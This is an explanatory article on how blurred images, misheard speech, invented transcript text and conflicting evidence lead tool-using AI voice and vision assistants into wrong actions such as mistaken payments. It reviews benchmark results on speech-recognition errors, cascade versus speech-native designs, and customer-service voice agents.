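# How uncertain images, audio and text lead AI assistants to wrong actions

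## From a photo or recording to an action

A tool-using AI assistant is a program that connects a large language model, which generates text, to other software that can send an email, move money, book a room or change a customer record. Many of these assistants now accept photographs, scanned documents, screenshots and speech as well as typed requests. An assistant's evidence is the text, images or audio it relies on to decide what to do, and each kind of input is a modality.

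AI assistants use other software through tool calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments, such as a city for a weather service. The application's own code then runs the tool and sends the output back, and the model either writes its reply or makes another call. Even when a call moves money, the model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, reserve the term "consequential actions" for calls that change an application's state or have effects outside it. This includes paying a bill, which does both, but not looking up a bank balance.

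Suppose a user photographs a plumber's invoice and says to the phone, "Pay this, but not before Friday." The photograph is blurred at the total, where the third digit could be an 8 or a 3, so the amount due is either 1,580 or 1,530 pounds. The assistant's payment tool takes a payee, an account number, an amount and a date as arguments.

### The links of the chain

The first link is the signal, meaning the pixels from the camera and the sound wave from the microphone. Some information is never captured, because the hand shook or nobody photographed the second page. More is lost on the way to the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the image guide for its Claude models, Claude processes a picture in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and pictures above a size limit are shrunk first. A picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449 on the newer models and to 1,456 by 819 on the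 rest. At the smaller of these sizes, a digit that was 30 pixels tall is about 11 pixels tall, and a few dots along the left edge separate an 8 from a 3. OpenAI describes a similar procedure with 32-pixel patches, and both companies state that their models receive no metadata, the hidden record in an image file that can hold the date and the device. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* gives the email and phone fields of a handwritten insurance form as examples of the small print that shrinking typically makes unreadable first. On the plumber's invoice, that would be the bank account number.

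Sound is reduced in a similar way. An earlier edition of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* says that Gemini models lower a recording's data rate, merge its channels into one and represent each second as 32 tokens, the units a model processes. The user's instruction takes perhaps two seconds to say, so it becomes about 64 tokens.

The next step is reading, which turns the signal into words and numbers. A recogniser can mistake the 8 for a 3 or drop the word "not". Even when the reading is correct, the text usually leaves out the alternatives, so an assistant that receives "1,580" can't tell from the text that "1,530" was almost as likely. A less obvious problem is that the assistant may barely use the image. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) calls an answer a "modality shortcut" when it relies instead on the text of the question or on what the model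 already knows. If the plumber quoted 1,530 pounds in an earlier message, an assistant can give that figure while hardly using the photograph, and the user can't tell this from the figure alone.

A claim goes further than a reading because it is a statement about the world, such as that this user owes this plumber 1,580 pounds. An invoice may show a net sum, the tax, a total and a deposit already paid, and the assistant has to identify the amount owed. It also has to work out which invoice "this" refers to and which date "Friday" means. At this step, the assistant often loses track of where on the page the figure came from, which makes the figure hard to check.

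The claim matters because the payment has preconditions, facts that must be true for the tool call to be right. The invoice must be genuine and unpaid, the account must belong to the plumber, the amount must be the sum due, and the date must be Friday or later. Lin, Cao and colleagues give this a compact form. They write *R(a)* for the facts that an action *a* requires, and they count the action as supported under one condition:

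Supported(*a*) ⇔ for every *r* in *R(a)*, the assistant has established *r* before *a*.

Each fact also has to be about the right item. In their example, an assistant must refund a duplicate charge, C2. Looking up another charge, C1, and finding that it was 49.99 dollars does not establish the amount of C2, even if C2 is also 49.99 dollars. Similarly, a spring invoice from the same plumber for 1,580 pounds does not establish anything about this one.

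The amount argument takes one number, so the model cannot enter "1,580, possibly 1,530" unless the developer has built a separate field for the remaining doubt. The arguments then go into a tool call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes each call conform to the tool's schema, the formal description of the fields and their types, but 1530 and 1580 are both valid numbers under that schema. A gate, which is program code outside the model that can allow, hold or block the call, would need other information to tell them apart. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already has. If the user has paid this plumber before, the account number can come from the saved payee rather than the small print in the photograph.

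The last step is the effect in the world, which a successful tool call does not guarantee. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, distinguish between choosing a tool, running it, observing what changed, and verifying that the change is the one the user wanted. A bank may accept a transfer instruction on Wednesday and reject the transfer on Friday for lack of funds, after the assistant has told the user that everything is arranged. Their term "agency closure" covers taking an authorised action, checking the result, repairing it if necessary, and telling the user what happened. OpenAI's *Voice agents* similarly recommends listening to a booking assistant's spoken confirmation and then checking which appointment the system actually saved.

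### Two designs for speech and two for images

How much of the original information is kept through the early steps depends on the system's design. In a cascade, one component transcribes speech and a language model works from the transcript. A speech-native model takes the audio directly.

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoffs of a cascade. A cascade can use a strong text model, and its transcript lets a developer see whether an error arose in the recognition or in the choice of tool. But it passes on recognition errors, adds delay and drops acoustic cues. Xu and colleagues list prosody (the melody and stress of speech) and overlapping voices among the cues that plain text loses. With two invoices on the table, "pay *this*" and "*pay* this" may mean different things, but their transcripts would be identical. A cascade can keep some of the uncertainty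 about which words were spoken. Older dialogue systems passed on word confusion networks, which are transcripts that keep the alternative words at each point, so that a later stage could weigh them.

A speech-native model can retain the cues, but it may not use them well, and developers have fewer intermediate steps to inspect. OpenAI also offers a mixed design, GPT-Live, in which one model conducts the conversation and hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. A condition such as "but not before Friday" could also be lost in that handover.

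Speech also raises a timing problem. Suppose the user says "Pay this", stops to find the calendar, and then adds the condition. A fast system may already be preparing the payment during the pause. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. They separate it from the acoustic question of whether the speaker has stopped. An assistant may have enough reason to start a reply after two seconds of silence, but that silence is a poor reason to send money.

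Images allow much the same choice. In one design, an optical character recognition (OCR) program extracts the text, and the language model never receives the picture. People can search the extracted text and compare it with other records, but it may lack the layout, the crossed-out line and the "PAID" stamp across the corner. In the other design, the model reads the image itself, so it can relate the blurred total to the line items above it. If those are legible and add up to 1,580, the blur hardly matters. But the model leaves no record of what it read unless the developer asks for one, and a transcript from the same model is not an independent check on its reading.

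### Five kinds of defective evidence

Evidence can be missing, degraded (by blur, for example) or forged. Even clear evidence can be ambiguous, and two clear pieces can contradict each other.

| Defect | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A message asks for payment and gives no amount | The photo cuts off the foot of the invoice, where the total stands | The recording starts after the user has named the payee |
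| Degraded | A faulty file conversion garbles some of the digits | Blur leaves both 1,580 and 1,530 possible | A passing lorry drowns the word "not" |
| Ambiguous | "Pay on 03/04" could mean 3 April or 4 March | The invoice shows two unlabelled totals | The spoken name fits both Reid and Reed in the address book |
| Contradictory | The email asks for 1,580 pounds, the agreed quote for 1,530 | The figures and the amount in words disagree | The user says "Friday the twelfth", and the twelfth is a Thursday |
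| Forged | A fraudster writes in the plumber's name with new bank details | An edited invoice carries the fraudster's account number | A cloned voice orders the payment |

These differences matter because the problems need different remedies. A second photograph fixes blur and may show a missing corner, but it doesn't clarify "03/04", which was already legible. Resolving that requires knowing what the writer meant.

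An assistant can most easily go wrong unnoticed when its sources contradict each other, since each looks fine alone. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether assistants know when not to act, says that proceeding in this case would mean "silently privileging one source". It counts reporting the disagreement to the user as a proper form of abstention, which means declining to answer or act because the evidence does not settle the matter. *Omni-Decision* (2026) separates insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence and gives conflict precedence when concrete values are incompatible. It does not count differences of format as conflicts. For example, "£1,580.00" on the invoice and "1580" in an email agree, so stopping over them would interrupt the user needlessly.

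Forgery is a different problem because good forged evidence is sharp, complete and consistent, so looking harder at it may not help. Anthropic states that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, and tells developers not to rely on Claude to detect fakes. It is safer to check the image against other information, such as the bank details that the plumber gave last year.

### Where the doubt comes from

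The five defects describe the evidence. A second distinction concerns the source of the doubt, and it bears more directly on what the assistant should do next. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, start from a standard division in statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's own lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle reduce. In the usual formula, the two add up to the total:

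H(E[*p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)]) = E[H(*p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*))] + I(*y*; *θ* | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer, and *θ* is the parameters of one of many plausible models. E is the average over those models, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty in the individual models' predictions. The second, I, measures how much those predictions differ between models.

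Ten models reading the blurred total make this concrete. If each gives 1,580 and 1,530 a probability of one half, their average is an even split, with an entropy of one bit, and all of the doubt lies in the photograph. If five are certain of 1,580 and five are certain of 1,530, the average is the same even split with the same one bit. Now all of the doubt lies in the models. A single score for total uncertainty is identical in the two cases, which is why Lin, Lan and colleagues argue that one number cannot choose the response. There is a practical snag too: a company normally runs one model, not ten. With nothing to disagree with, the second term becomes zero, and the formula attributes all the doubt to the input even where the model simply lacks a fact. (Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, its calibration, is a further question.)

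An assistant that is unsure what the input says or means should ask the user, who can read the paper invoice aloud or say which Friday they meant. It should look up facts it doesn't know, such as whether banks are open that Friday, because a calendar will have the answer and the user may not know either.

Tools add uncertainty because a search can return an old page and a payee lookup can return a closed account. An assistant can check for such errors by repeating the query or consulting a second source, but models do not reliably discount bad tool output on their own. *ToolGate* (2026) tested this with photographs known to contain a certain object, replacing a detector's output with a line of text reporting that the object was absent. The model's probability of answering that the object was visible fell sharply, and an instruction to distrust tools that contradict the picture reversed only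 part of the drop. A text-extraction tool that returns "1,530" could similarly mislead a model that had correctly read 1,580.

These borders are not sharp. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that noise in a tool result looks irreducible at first, yet the assistant can often reduce it by querying again. The blurred digit is similar. Further processing of the photograph may not recover it, but the user still has the invoice. They also stress that early errors carry forward. Once the assistant has written down 1,530, it can treat the figure as settled in every later step, and it may be confident in the final step only because it did so.

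### A wrong caption and a wrong payment

Suppose the assistant only had to caption the photograph, and wrote "plumber's invoice, 1,530 pounds" when the total was 1,580. Only one digit is wrong, and anyone with the picture can check the caption and correct it without harm. The assistant could also have written a better caption, "1,530 or 1,580 pounds".

Unlike a caption, a payment can't express uncertainty. It sends one amount to one account on one day, and correcting the mistake in the chat doesn't reverse it. An assistant can also read every digit on an invoice correctly and still pay on the wrong day. If it guesses that a blurred amount is 1,580 and is right, the caption is correct. The payment is correct too, but it is unsupported by Lin, Cao and colleagues' definition because the assistant didn't establish the amount before acting. The same guess on the next blurred invoice may underpay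 a plumber by 50 pounds, and the user may not find out until the plumber calls.

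## Misheard words and wrong tool calls

A thermostat command shows how a misheard word can lead to a wrong action. A user says "Set the temperature to 22" to an assistant with a cascade design. The recogniser picks the words that best fit the sound. "Twenty-two" and "thirty-two" differ only in their first syllable, so a door slamming during that syllable may be enough to make it write "Set the temperature to 32". The language model receives an ordinary sentence, picks the right tool and returns `set_temp(32)`. Since 32 is a valid number, the application runs the call and the heating comes on.

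Now suppose the recogniser gets the number right and writes "a" instead of "the". "Set a temperature to 22" is slightly odd English, but the call is still `set_temp(22)`. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, use this pair of errors to explain what is wrong with the usual measure of automatic speech recognition (ASR), the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of added words and *N* the number of words spoken. The command has five words, so each of the two errors gives a rate of 1/5, or 20%. A clipped transcript, "Set temperature 22", lacks two words, so its rate is 40%. That is twice the rate of the transcript that overheats the house, even though most assistants would still set the right temperature from the clipped one.

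### Which words change the call

Wang and colleagues measured this with a protocol called SpeechEvalX. They used 594 spoken English requests, half from *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) and half from BFCL Audio, both test sets for voice assistants that use tools. The right response is a single tool call for 540 of the requests and no call for the other 54. Three speech recognisers transcribed the audio, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to each transcript.

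With the true text, the model got the whole decision right, including the arguments, in 82.3% of cases. That fell to 74.9% with transcripts from Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI's widely used open recogniser), 73.2% with SenseVoice-Small and 71.9% with Paraformer-large. Their word error rates were 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, so the measure ranked these three recognisers correctly, but it doesn't show which errors led to wrong decisions.

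To test how the role of an altered word affects tool calls, Wang and colleagues edited the true transcripts. They picked 210 requests that could take one clear edit in each of seven roles. Within each request, they kept the number and type of edits the same and varied only the role of the altered word. Some edits broke a correct call, and occasionally one turned a wrong call into a right one by luck. The net loss is the number of broken calls minus the number of fixed calls, divided by 210. They then tested a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same edits.

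| Role of the altered word | Calls broken | Calls put right | Net loss (points) | Net loss, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other non-critical word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Function word ("the", "a") | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Word that selects the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
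| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |

Numbers and negations clearly matter far more than articles. It is less certain whether a lost "not" is worse than a wrong digit, because the 95% intervals overlap (16.7 to 27.6 points for numbers, 20.0 to 31.9 for negations). Errors in function words also broke eight calls.

The drop in the number row is smaller than you would expect from the thermostat example. If the 210 requests resembled the full set, the model got about 173 of them right before the edits. An edit like 22 to 32 should have made nearly all of those wrong, but only 51 went wrong. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the others stayed right. Perhaps other words in the request sometimes revealed the original number, or the scoring rule accepted the altered value. The 21.9-point drop is an average over their particular edits, and the risk from a misheard number must be much higher for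 a bare command like the thermostat's.

The seven rows contain 216 broken calls. In 103 of them (47.7%), the model chose the right tool and the right fields but put a wrong value in one field. Another 48 (22.2%) had missing or invalid arguments, and 42 (19.4%) went to the wrong tool. In 17 (7.9%), the model called a tool when it should not have, or failed to call one when it should have, and 6 (2.8%) were too malformed for software to read. Wrong values, the largest group, are also the hardest for an application to notice because they usually have the right format.

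The recognisers' own errors had a different mix. Across the three sets of transcripts, 236 had an error in a function word's non-critical counterparts, 201 in a function word, 104 in a number and 42 in a negation. A wrong call followed in 20 of the 42 transcripts with a damaged negation, 35 of the 104 with a damaged number and 19 of the 201 with a function-word error. Many transcripts contained several errors, so these counts don't show which error caused a wrong call. They do suggest that recognisers seldom lose a "not", but that a wrong call often follows when they do.

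Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which edits would break a call. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Predictions based on little more than the amount and type of editing scored 0.62. Adding two measures of how far the meaning had shifted raised the score to 0.70, a flag for whether the word mattered to the task raised it to 0.73, and the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. This method is useful for choosing a recogniser, but it can't protect a live call because it needs the true transcript and the right action. Live systems have to rely on clues such as the recogniser's own word scores, which a later section covers.

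The study's evidence is limited. Both language models are small by current standards, the speech is synthetic and in English, and every request needs at most one call. Only 54 requests need no call, so the fall in accuracy on them from 88.9% to 81.5% is a difference of four requests.

### The same request typed and spoken

Laskar and colleagues tested seven models that accept speech directly: three from OpenAI's GPT-Realtime family, two of Google's Gemini Flash Live models, and the open models Qwen3-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. They took requests from text benchmarks with agreed answers and used speech synthesis to read them aloud in six voices. Since the right answer stays the same, if a model handles a request when it is typed but fails when it is spoken, the speech is the likely cause.

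One benchmark, Confetti, supplied 313 requests from longer conversations, each of which needs a tool call with correct arguments. The other, When2Call, supplied 300 requests that test whether the model can tell when to call a tool and when to ask a question, answer directly or admit that it can't help. Laskar and colleagues compared how three of the seven models handled Confetti requests as typed text, as speech and as transcripts that GPT-4o-Transcribe made from the speech (a cascade).

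| Model | Confetti, typed | Confetti, direct speech | Confetti, cascade | When2Call, right when a call was needed | When2Call, right when no call was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 74.1% | 58.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 92.7% | 43.9% |

These models scored between 1.8 and 4.8 points lower on Confetti with direct speech. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with average spoken scores across all seven ranging from 23.1 to 70.4.

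The 1.8-point gap is smaller than the 7.4 to 10.4 points that Wang and colleagues found with real transcripts, partly because of the test's design. Only the user's last request was spoken. The model received the earlier conversation as text, including any names or dates the user had already mentioned. The scoring also gives partial credit for text values that are close to the right one. However, faulty clips may have widened the gap. Two people who listened to a sample judged 97.7% of the clean clips faithful to the original request, which suggests that the speech program got about one clip in forty wrong before the model heard it.

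When a model passed a typed request but failed the spoken version, the most common reason was a wrong argument value. This was true of all three models: wrong values made up 57.2% of such failures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 39.5% for Qwen3-Omni, similar to the 47.7% in SpeechEvalX. But between a quarter and just over a third of the failures were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool, so hearing the words correctly might not close the whole gap between spoken and typed requests.

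In When2Call, Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that didn't, so it called a tool for more than half of the latter. GPT-Realtime-1.5's two rates were closer together. For an assistant that can spend money, an unnecessary call is usually worse than a missed one, and a single accuracy score doesn't show how often unnecessary calls happen. The requests were spoken, and these figures don't separate errors caused by mishearing from a general readiness to call tools.

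Vague wording lowered scores more than speech did. In a separate test with typed input only, Laskar and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rewrite the Confetti requests with less specific words, for example "this airport" for "San Diego Airport". The earlier conversation was supposed to make the meaning clear. Qwen3-Omni fell from 62.2 to 37.6, a loss of 24.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for clear spoken requests. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a text model, fell from 75.9 to 61.0. Some rewrites may have removed details that appeared nowhere else, which no model could have recovered, so these drops may overstate the effect of vagueness. People tend to say "that one" and "the usual place" when they talk, and even a perfect transcript of those words would be vague.

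### Codes, addresses and file names

Everyday requests contain few of the strings that software needs to receive exactly, character for character. For *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) had 85 people dictate 300 English workplace passages containing 1,482 such values, from prices and dates to web addresses and computer commands. They ran 19 speech recogniser set-ups on the audio without hints about its content. They counted a value as recovered if the transcript contained enough to reconstruct it uniquely. For example, a phone number transcribed without its hyphens, as "212 555 0104", was accepted, but "500 micrograms" was not accepted for 500 milligrams.

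The best system, OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe, recovered 91.8% of the values, but it recovered every value in only 68.7% of the recordings. The difference is largely because each recording held about five values. If each value has an independent 91.8% chance of being recovered, the chance of recovering all five is 0.918⁵, or about 65%. A booking with a name, a date, a time, a phone number and a reference code has the same problem.

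Across all systems, 93.7% of numbers and measurements were recovered. The median system recovered 46.8% of web addresses, 52.0% of commands and 63.1% of email addresses. In these three categories, a dot or a dash can be part of the value. For example, the command option `--dry-run` doesn't work if it is transcribed as "dry run", but standard word error rates ignore punctuation, so this would not count as an error.

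AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest word error rate, at 4.3%, but ranked twelfth for value recovery. Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation between word error rate and value recovery was −0.28, where −1 would mean that fewer word errors always went with better recovery and 0 would mean no relation. For whole recordings, it was −0.22. These correlations deserve some caution because 19 systems is a small sample and several come from the same companies. They are also much weaker than in the first version of the paper, which reported −0.73 for both, from 12 systems. The second version added seven systems and stopped penalising harmless formatting differences, so it is unclear which change weakened the correlations.

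Besimple AI, the company behind the benchmark, also funded the work. The speakers dictated carefully, and no software acted on the transcripts. An assistant with a contact list would probably recover more names and addresses than these recognisers did from sound alone.

In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) passed transcripts to agents that operate a computer. They recorded 31.8 hours of people speaking instructions from two existing benchmarks. OSWorld has tasks on a graphical desktop, with recordings of around 12 seconds. The spoken instructions for WildClawBench's command-line tasks are longer, typically almost two minutes.

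On OSWorld, a Gemini agent completed 61.8% of the tasks from written instructions and between 55.4% and 58.9% from unrepaired transcripts of speech. The recognisers differed much more on WildClawBench, which has longer instructions. Those runs used synthetic speech to keep the cost down. The agent scored 40.8% with the original text, 24.2% with transcripts from Parakeet, a dedicated recogniser made by NVIDIA, and 40.8% with transcripts from Gemini. It scored only 36.4% with a perfect text of the spoken wording, so rewording a written instruction for speech may already lose information. But averages varied by up to 3.6 points between rounds, and a Gemini transcript can hardly be better than a perfect one, so small differences here mean little.

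Chiba and colleagues broke the WildClawBench instructions into 549 separate requirements and checked which ones were preserved in the transcripts. For a given task and recogniser, word error rate (as an accuracy score) had a correlation of only 0.22 with the agent's result. A score based on the preserved requirements, combined according to the task's marking scheme, had a correlation of 0.47. When they averaged each set-up over all its tasks, the correlation for word error rate rose to 0.51. This fits the SpeechEvalX result that word error rate can give some indication of a recogniser's general quality while being nearly useless for a particular instruction.

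Repairing the transcript afterwards helped the agent little overall. Chiba and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to correct garbled technical terms in Parakeet's output, drawing on the files that the agent could see. Over 50 tasks, this raised the share of the task's value that survived transcription from 33.4% to 54.8%, but the agent's score only moved from 22.6% to 22.7%. The score did rise, from 40.6% to 52.5%, on 15 tasks chosen in advance because their files held the most relevant material. On the remaining tasks, the agent presumably failed for other reasons or had already worked out the misspelt names itself.

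### Words that nobody spoke

A recogniser can also write words when there was no speech. The correct transcript is then empty, so *N* is zero and the word error rate is undefined, because its formula divides by *N*.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) attributes the problem to Whisper's design. A language model writes the transcript, guided by the sound. When the sound offers little guidance, the model continues with whatever text its training made likely, such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from people with and without a language disorder through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses. *Reducing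 Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that in 2025 Barański and colleagues got text from Whisper large-v3 on 40.3% of recordings without speech.

Zolkepli's measurements from September 2026 show higher rates of invented text. On 42 clips of plain room noise, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26, or 61.9%, and at least a punctuation mark for the rest. It wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Zolkepli notes that published rates for the same model on the same audio differ more than tenfold, depending on whether a lone full stop counts as an invention. He tested the model without a voice activity detector. Many products use one to discard stretches without speech before the audio reaches the recogniser, so their rates should be lower.

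Training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech can also make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper, which its developers had trained with non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that the audio did contain, against 69.8% for the original large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated words, so it could miss a user saying "no, no, no". Zolkepli got a better balance by training on synthesised speech of the typical invented phrases alongside the clips without speech. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%.

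Speech recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. For *HALAS* (2026), people checked transcripts of company earnings calls from seven current recognisers and found invented text from all seven. The rate depends on the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of at most 0.014% on English speech for several newer recognisers built around language models, rising to as much as 1.8% where speakers mix languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found that two speech-native models had low rates on parliamentary speeches and rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone conversations. Zolkepli's search for failures suggests one reason for this variation, which is that cutting the silences out of test audio mostly removes the problem. He found failures in 54.70% of clips from untrimmed YouTube audio, but in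 only 0.41% of clips from a podcast and YouTube collection that its makers had trimmed to speech.

An assistant's microphone records silences as well as speech. In the invoice example, the user says "Pay this" and stops to look for the calendar, and that pause is the kind of audio that produces invented text. An invented "Thank you for watching" would do no harm there, but an invented date or name could do a lot, since the language model in a cascade receives only the words. These studies scored transcripts and didn't run tools, so they don't show how often invented text leads to a wrong tool call.

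### Cascades compared with speech-native models

There is only weak evidence that an assistant should skip the transcript. On Confetti, the cascade was 0.9 points better than direct speech for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 0.4 points worse for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 1.5 points worse for Qwen3-Omni. With only 313 requests, these differences are too small to favour either design.

One explanation is that some speech-native models make a kind of transcript internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech-native models with cascades that used the same underlying language model. On a news-sorting task, the speech-native model Ultravox and its cascade chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time when both failed. Most of those errors occurred in reasoning after a correct transcription, but the two could also mishear the same word. Both turned "mountie" into "Amante" and lost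 the clue that the question was about Canada. Qwen2-Audio resembled its cascade much less, so the result doesn't hold for every model. The paper tested classification and general knowledge, not tool calls, and its models are now rather old.

Tests with tool calls have given mixed results. Jain and colleagues conclude that cascades do better, and their best one, Whisper with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, filled in arguments correctly in 60.6% of English cases. Yet the speech-native KimiAudio, with 7 billion parameters, reached 57.6%, slightly above the 56.3% of a cascade with a language model of similar size. Another speech-native model, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 1.7%. It picked the right tool in 83% of cases but almost never produced a call in the required format, so its score is weak evidence of how well it understood the speech. Jain and colleagues left out the commercial speech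 models because of their cost.

*Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) tested commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. For double requests such as "Defrost the windshield and find a charger", the speech-native Qwen3-Omni chose the right tools more often than a cascade of Whisper and Gemma 27B (74.7% against 62.8%), but got the complete call right less often (28.6% against 36.9%). For commands with a value, such as "Set the temperature to 72", an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got only 10.1% exactly right from the true text and 10.8% from Whisper's transcripts, so transcription errors don't explain its low scores.

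A stronger language model doesn't make up for errors in the transcript either. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that recognition errors lowered different language models' scores by about the same amount, although some models were much better at answering questions. In Korean, one wrong character can change a question's meaning. Warning the models that the transcript might contain errors barely helped, changing four models' exact-match scores by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points. Giving a model the audio itself recovered part of the loss. This is the best argument for speech-native models in the evidence here, since a model is more likely to guess the original words correctly when it still has the sound.

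For many users, the choice of speech recogniser matters more than the choice between a cascade and a speech-native model. Jain and colleagues also tested six Indian languages, where the best cascade filled in arguments correctly in 39.2% of cases and KimiAudio in 28.2%. When they replaced Whisper's transcripts with the true text, scores in the languages other than Hindi rose by at least 24%. In most of those languages, a recogniser made for Indian languages recovered roughly 40 to 55% of the accuracy lost to transcription errors. A developer can replace the recogniser in a cascade without changing the language model, whereas a speech-native model would need new training.

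## Live calls with noise, accents and interruptions

Most of the speech tests so far gave an assistant one recorded request and scored one response. In a phone call, the evidence arrives in pieces over several minutes, often while the assistant is talking. Suppose someone calls a shop to change the delivery address on an order. The caller pauses halfway through the order number, and the voice activity detector, which decides when a person has stopped speaking, passes on the first half as if it were the whole number. The caller gives a house number and corrects it two seconds later, when the assistant may already have sent the change. The caller then tells a courier at the door, "Just leave it there," which the assistant may take as an instruction. The assistant also has to combine a first name, a surname and a postcode from separate answers to find the account. Any of these can lead to a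 wrong tool call even if the speech recogniser gets every word right.

### Calls scored by the final database

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the caller from a written brief, and a speech program voices its lines. Both sides can talk at once (full duplex). After the call, software compares the company's database with the state that the right actions would have produced, and a language model checks that the agent gave the caller the required information. An agent that leaves the wrong address on an order therefore fails the task, even if the call was friendly.

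The clean calls have American voices, telephone-quality sound and no noise or interruptions. The realistic calls use five other voices, four of them with strong accents. They also have street or indoor noise, a car horn or a barking dog about once a minute, and short dropouts. The callers sometimes cough, speak to other people, interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm".

| System | All tasks, typed or clean audio | All tasks, realistic audio | Retail, typed or clean audio | Telecoms, typed or clean audio |
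|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, typed | 85% | – | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, typed | 54% | – | 76% | 34% |
| xAI voice agent | 51% | 38% | 48% | 58% |
| OpenAI voice agent | 49% | 35% | 71% | 28% |
| Google voice agent | 31% | 26% | 45% | 20% |

GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in text, while the voice agents solved 31–51% on clean audio and 26–38% on realistic audio. But GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, and a caller won't wait for that. GPT-4.1, which answers without such reasoning, solved 54%, only 3 points more than the best voice agent on clean audio. In telecoms, xAI's agent did much better than GPT-4.1. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents therefore probably comes from reasoning rather than sound.

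Retail is a better test of hearing because the tasks depend on names, email addresses and order numbers. GPT-4.1 scored higher there than all three voice agents. The smallest gap, with OpenAI's agent, was 8.8 points over two runs, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.032).

### Separate effects of noise, accents and turn-taking

Ray and colleagues also added one difficulty at a time to the retail calls. "Turn-taking" here covers interruptions, murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people.

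| Voice agent | Clean | Noise only | Accents only | Turn-taking only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% | 39% |
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% | 30% |

Noise lowered scores the least on average. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by 1, while turn-taking lowered Google's by 11 and OpenAI's by 14. These figures suggest that a caller with an accent might benefit more from switching to another company's agent than from moving to a quieter room.

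Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. For example, xAI's agent scored 30% with accents alone and 39% with accents, noise and interruptions together, although noise is unlikely to improve performance. That nine-point difference is about ten of the 114 tasks.

The accents were also synthetic. Ray and colleagues gave the speech program a written description of each caller. One was of a man from Dhaka with a strong Bengali accent and slow, distracted speech that sounds far away. Another combined a Sichuan accent with fast speech. The comparison therefore mixes accent with pace, mood and distance from the phone. Real people from Dhaka or Sichuan may also sound different from the synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative rather than definitive.

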